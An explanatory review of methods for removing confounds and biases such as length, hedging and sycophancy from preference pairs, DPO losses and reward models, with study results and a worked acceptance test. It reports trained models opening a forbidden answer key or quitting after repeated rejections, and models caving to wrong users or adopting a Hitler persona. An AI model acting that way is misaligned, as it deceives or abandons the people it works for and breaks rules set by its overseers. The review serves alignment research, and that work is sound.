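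Removing the rejected response does not remove the comparison, because training still moves the model from what it would have written towards the target, and the model learns from every difference between the two. Here the target is calmer, but it also answers the question, whereas the frustrated reply may have given up, so tone and commitment to an answer are as confounded as in the Gemma 2 pairs. The target also doesn't address the user's objections, because the model wrote it before there were any. In one of Shah's examples, after 13 rejections the trained model works through the puzzle again and repeats the right answer. The same training would teach it to repeat a wrong answer if its first reply was wrong.

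Some side effects made the model more likely to go along with the prompt, not more stubborn. On a test with a misleading argument in the prompt, the trained model gave the biased answer 14.4 percentage points more often than the original. Shah suggests that the calm targets taught it to engage with other views instead of pushing back. It also became more likely to adopt the persona of a figure such as Hitler when biographical facts followed the question. Its alignment score on the persona test fell from 77.8 to 48.0, compared with 67.8 for the control. The rejections in the training data were messages like "that's not right", with no argument to assess, so the data did not distinguish staying calm from going along.

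The method's effect on responses to dangerous requests is unclear. The main text of the paper by Gautam and colleagues reports that the rate of successful attacks rose from 49% to 87%, but its appendix and Shah's post both describe the same figures as refusal rates. If they are refusal rates, this is a large improvement, but anyone reusing the method should repeat the test.

A model's own replies also reflect its existing faults. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that consistency training suppressed some unstable faults but strengthened consistent ones, especially sycophancy. It recommends correcting the consistent faults before training and testing the model again afterwards.

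The choice of examples may explain why consistency training worked on Gemma when the imitation training by Soligo and colleagues did not. Their 650 calm replies came from conversations of at most three turns, which may have contained too little of the pressure that causes severe distress. Their DPO model was far calmer, but when it had to continue a very distressed reply, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated. The consistency examples include the model's earlier frustrated turns, so they might teach recovery better, but nobody has compared the two methods on that test.

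Jhaveri and colleagues found that training a model on its own solutions, narrated neutrally, changed its behaviour in general and not just its response to rejection. They gave the original and trained models the same conversations, then offered chances to misbehave, such as opening a forbidden answer key or quitting. After seven rejections, the misbehaviour rate was 64.7% for the original model and 48.4% for the trained one. The reduction was about as large after neutral conversations. A developer should therefore compare such training solutions with the model's current replies to the same inputs, checking for differences in commitment, length and response to the user's objection.

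### Which option to try first

Each of these experiments tests only one or two of the options, so any ranking is partly a judgement.

With a few hundred pairs, editing is the best first choice. Selection would leave too few pairs, whereas edits can supply the missing combinations, such as a calm reply that gives no answer and a distressed one that does. At this size, a person can read every edit and catch a changed answer. Training on 280 pairs worked on Gemma, which suggests a small dataset is enough when the unwanted behaviour is strong. If nobody can check the edits, reweighting the original pairs is safer. Consistency training comes next, mainly for cases where the model stays calm only on the clean prompt. Borrowing responses from other prompts is a poor fit because the borrowed responses would far outnumber the carefully built pairs.

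With tens of thousands of pairs or more, selection should come first. The developer can sample several responses per prompt from the model being trained, match or balance them on the known confounds, and use DCRM to choose among the remaining pairs. This method uses natural text, and the pool is large enough that the developer can discard most candidates. Editing comes second, for combinations that the model rarely produces, because nobody can read 100,000 edits and a reviser's habits would repeat throughout the data. Borrowed responses are worth adding if the wanted feature depends on the prompt. Consistency training comes last, since a large pool will usually contain real contrasts, which can show the model when to stay calm without agreeing.

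## Correcting the reward or the loss, and checking for new biases

Sometimes a developer cannot change the preference pairs, perhaps because the raters have left or because another company trained the reward model and released it without the data. The developer can still correct the loss during training or the reward afterwards. Most published corrections target length, which is easy to measure.

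### Penalising length in the DPO loss

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, added a length penalty to DPO. They subtract α|y| from the reward in the penalised objective, where |y| is the number of tokens in response y and α sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal model then multiplies the reference probability by e^((r − α|y|)/β). Solving for r gives the usual implicit reward plus α|y|, so the loss becomes

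−log σ( β log( π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x) ) − β log( π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x) ) + α(|A| − |B|) ).

The new term attributes part of the rater's choice to length. When the chosen response A is the longer one, the term is positive and the model learns less from the pair, so the term is not a bonus for length. With α = 0.01 and a chosen response 100 tokens longer, the term equals 1, and the pair's push at the start of training is 1 − σ(1) = 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the push is 0.73.

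Park and colleagues tested this on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. In HH-RLHF, chosen responses were only about 5% longer than rejected ones, yet ordinary DPO roughly doubled the length of the model's answers. With the penalty, answers stayed close to their original length. GPT-4 preferred them up to 20% more often than equally short answers from models trained with a larger β instead.

They also found an early sign of a problem that affects every method in this section. DPO's implicit reward had almost no correlation with length on the training pairs. But length explained 30–46% of the variation in that reward on the trained model's own answers, so a check limited to the training pairs would have missed the bias.

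### Separate scores for length and quality

ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model two outputs. One learns to account for length and the other for quality, and only the quality score goes into reinforcement learning. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) compared their method with a version of ODIN they rebuilt on a small open model.

Kim and colleagues' method partly repairs the data. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite responses, changing their length but not their content. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of its rewrites reversed a reward model's choice, which was true of 47% of pairs. They then retrained the reward model to prefer the other response once the lengths matched, and to prefer an original response to a version of the same length with worse content.

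The table shows each reward model's accuracy on Chatbot Arena pairs where people preferred a much shorter response, and how language models trained on each reward performed against Llama-2-7B-chat.

| Reward model | Right when the shorter response won | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Answer length, relative to uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 25% | 28% | 19% | 100% |
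| ODIN, rebuilt | 46% | 11% | 12% | 50% |
| Retrained on rewrites | 49% | 33% | 37% | 55% |

Both corrections halved the length of the answers, but only the retrained reward model also raised the win rate. The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because guessing would be right 50% of the time. Every reward model in the comparison also averaged about 50% on RewardBench, no better than guessing. On the harder RewardBench 2, the paper lists an average of 25.0% for the uncorrected model, but its five category scores average 29.3%, which is higher than any corrected model's average. The corrections clearly removed a preference for length, but only the win rates are evidence that they improved the judgement of quality.

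### Removing a direction from the reward model

*One Bias After Another*, published in March 2026, corrects finished reward models without retraining them. It covers five models. Four are strong, three from the Skywork family and one from AllenAI, and the fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa that does little better than guessing on RewardBench 2.

The correction acts on the list of numbers, h, that the network computes just before it produces the reward. To find the direction for length, the researchers average h over long answers, average it over short answers to the same questions, and subtract. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives a direction p. The corrected numbers are

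h_new = h − α(p · h)p,

where p · h measures how much of the feature the network registers in this response. With α = 1 the correction removes that component completely. If the reward is a weighted sum w · h, as it usually is, it changes by −α(p · h)(w · p). A response's score therefore moves only if the network registers the feature and the reward depended on it.

The researchers measured five biases:

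- **Length.** They compared each wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with a correct answer of about 171 words, and then with a padded version of about 477 words. An unbiased reward model would pick the correct answer equally often in both comparisons.
- **Overconfidence.** They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers and recorded how much less often the reward model preferred them to wrong ones.
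- **Sycophancy.** They chose questions that the reward model judged correctly, added a user's wrong suggestion, and counted how often it then preferred the wrong answer.
- **Answer order.** They moved the correct option through positions A to D and recorded how much accuracy varied.
- **Model style.** They measured how much more probable each response was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward.

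In the table, arrows show the change after correction. The length gap is accuracy with padded correct answers minus accuracy with ordinary ones. The last column shows the effect of correcting for length, hedging, stated confidence and answer order together.

| Reward model | Length gap, points | Hedging penalty, points | Sides with a wrong user | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 63% | 26.4% → 25.6% |
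| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 43% | 69.8% → 68.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 24% | 85.4% → 85.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 58% | 79.8% → 77.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 31% | 89.4% → 88.9% |

The four newer models penalised long answers, probably because their developers had tried to remove the opposite bias. The correction for length worked on all but Skywork-Llama-8B, where the change was within the margin of error. The correction for hedging worked on every model.

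The study also tested whether the confidence labels that reward models attach to answers ("low", "medium" or "high") match the answers' correctness. The best correction strength varied by model. Full correction raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, the correlation in Skywork-Llama-8B stayed at 0.35.

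The correction only partly removed the effect of answer order. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four answer positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, while Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

Sycophancy was hard to correct. On one set of reasoning tasks, the correction reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong users from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced agreement with users who were right, on questions the model would otherwise have misjudged, from 57.0% to 16.8%. This loss is unsurprising, because the direction separates agreement from disagreement without distinguishing justified agreement from mistaken agreement. On mathematics, AllenAI's model sided with wrong users more often after the correction.

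The researchers also classify model style as resistant, because it is mixed up with content and has several sources. The correlation between style and reward averaged about 0.1, but was 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

The corrections reduced general accuracy only slightly, by at most two points on RewardBench 2 when applied together. The researchers' test was lenient, since any loss reliably smaller than five points passed, and five points is the whole gap between the top five models on that leaderboard. When they used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of this gain came from DeBERTa.

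The length correction did not succeed on every dataset. The researchers had found the length direction using mathematics answers, where AllenAI's model penalised long responses. On the general prompts of RewardBench 2, that model's rewards already rose with length, and the correction raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44. A correction can therefore reduce a bias on the data used to fit it but increase that bias on other data.

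### When the correction moves the bias

Three of the same researchers object more broadly to such corrections, including their own. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that reducing one bias can redirect training towards another.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They did four training runs for each of three values of λ.

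| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open-ended trivia | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the model less accurate and more confident on open-ended questions. A multiple-choice test would have shown no harm. The model's stated confidence also became less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. The probability that a random correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause them.

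These results are good evidence that the penalty harmed the model, but weaker evidence that the pressure moved to confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence in the new model's responses, or whether the model refused more often. The four runs at λ = 8 differed a lot, with a 95% interval of 29–52% for trivia accuracy. The experiment used one language model, one reward model and one set of prompts.

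### Why fixed data cannot show the problem

The mechanism is the covariance effect that Shapira and colleagues derived. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and those features follow a normal distribution in the starting model's responses. Training then moves the average of feature j by

(1/β) × Σₖ wₖ Cov(fₖ, fⱼ).

If a correction removes a weight of 1 on length, the average of every other feature fⱼ changes by −Cov(length, fⱼ)/β. Models tend to write longer hedges when they are unsure, so length and confidence may have a negative covariance, say −0.5. With β = 1, removing the reward for length raises average confidence by 0.5, even though the weight on confidence has not changed.

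Whether a correction helps depends on the covariance in the responses the language model writes. Developers usually fit and check a correction on a fixed set of responses from other models, where the covariance may be different. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the set includes the true quality of every response. Their proof uses one reward model, one correction, one audit dataset and four starting models. The table uses β = 1 and 0.1 for a value that the proof leaves open.

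| Covariance of length with another unwanted feature | Covariance of length with quality | Change in the other feature | Change in quality | Their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases look identical in the audit data. However, the definition of substitution is broad, since it covers any change in another unwanted feature. In the two middle rows that feature becomes rarer, which a developer might welcome, so a practical test should count only increases.

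A developer can partly get around the proof by sampling the audit responses from the starting model and weighting each one by e^(r/β) to estimate what training would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes.

Lamparth and colleagues set several conditions for calling a correction successful. The trained model's responses must improve in true quality, and no other unwanted feature on a list stated in advance may change. The list should include at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Developers should repeat the test with starting models from at least two families. They should also report the spread of the rewards before and after the correction, because halving every reward affects training in the same way as doubling β but doesn't change accuracy at ranking pairs.

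If quality falls after the correction, one recommendation is to try it at partial strength. If quality improves at a lower strength, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction has probably removed something useful along with the bias.

### Published repairs under the same standard

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repairs and found that none met their conditions. Five lowered quality in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the review's own new tests. Papers on another 12 reported better quality in a trained model's responses but did not report enough about other unwanted features. Papers on the remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the quality of a trained model's responses. Because evidence on these last 25 repairs is missing, the review does not show that they failed.

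Their new tests compared removing a length direction with a 2025 calibration method, which estimates the usual reward at each length and subtracts it. Across all responses to one set of prompts, calibration reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But choosing the best of 64 responses compares only responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. With AllenAI's reward model, calibration reduced accuracy on math problems from 71.5% to 67.9%.

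Removing the direction worked better overall, but it also failed with AllenAI's model on general prompts, where the responses chosen after the correction won only 46% of comparisons with those chosen before it.

The objection also applies to length-penalised DPO, since in theory its ideal solution is the same as the one obtained by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the two-output design more than doubled errors on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

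A length penalty might also increase sycophancy. Among 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. However, sycophancy did not change reliably in the GRPO experiment.

### An acceptance test

These results suggest a test for any repair to the data, the loss or the reward. In the case of distress and commitment, suppose a developer has a reward model that rewards calm but also rewards giving a definite answer. The developer tries to repair it by subtracting the estimated contribution of commitment, aiming for a calmer model that commits to answers about as often as it did before.

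The developer first uses the original pair audit to list the features to measure, and sets a limit on how far each may worsen. The developer then trains three copies of the same starting model with identical settings. One copy uses the uncorrected reward and another uses the repaired reward. The third is a control, whose reward has an equally large correction for something irrelevant, such as whether the reply starts with a vowel.

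The developer then measures every listed feature in new replies from all the models. To measure calm and commitment separately, the prompts must include hostile messages about both answerable and unanswerable questions. A good reply is calm in either case, but it gives a definite answer only when there is one and otherwise says that there is none. The figures below are invented.

| Replies to a hostile message | Starting model | Uncorrected reward | Repaired reward | Control arm |
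|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express distress | 40% | 8% | 10% | 9% |
| Give a definite answer, answerable questions | 70% | 88% | 71% | 87% |
| Give a definite answer, unanswerable questions | 20% | 45% | 22% | 44% |
| Switch from a right answer to a wrong one | 15% | 14% | 29% | 15% |

The repair fails because it replaces one bias with another. The first three rows look good, with distress almost as low as with the uncorrected reward and commitment back to its original level. But the repaired model now gives in to false objections almost twice as often, a rise of 14 points. With 400 replies per figure, the margin of error on that rise is about 6 points, and the control arm shows no such rise.

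The repair would also have failed if distress had returned to 35%, because it would have removed most of the effect the developer wanted. If the model still gave definite answers to 40% of unanswerable questions, the confound would remain. If that rate fell to 50% on answerable questions, the repair would have overcorrected. The two kinds of question need separate figures because rates of 50% and 40% have the same average as the original 70% and 20%.

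If the control arm had also given in more often, the cause would be corrections of that size in general rather than this specific one, but the model would still be unfit for release.

To pass, a result must have its whole margin of error within the limit set in advance, which may require more replies; a lack of statistical significance is not enough. Several training runs are also needed, because the runs with the strongest length penalty differed so much. The judge of quality should be independent of the reward model, since a judge with the same preferences would approve of the same faults.

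The test covers only the features on the list. To look for others, the developer can pair the repaired and uncorrected models' replies to each prompt, apply the feature-finding methods described earlier to these pairs, and add any new features to the next test.
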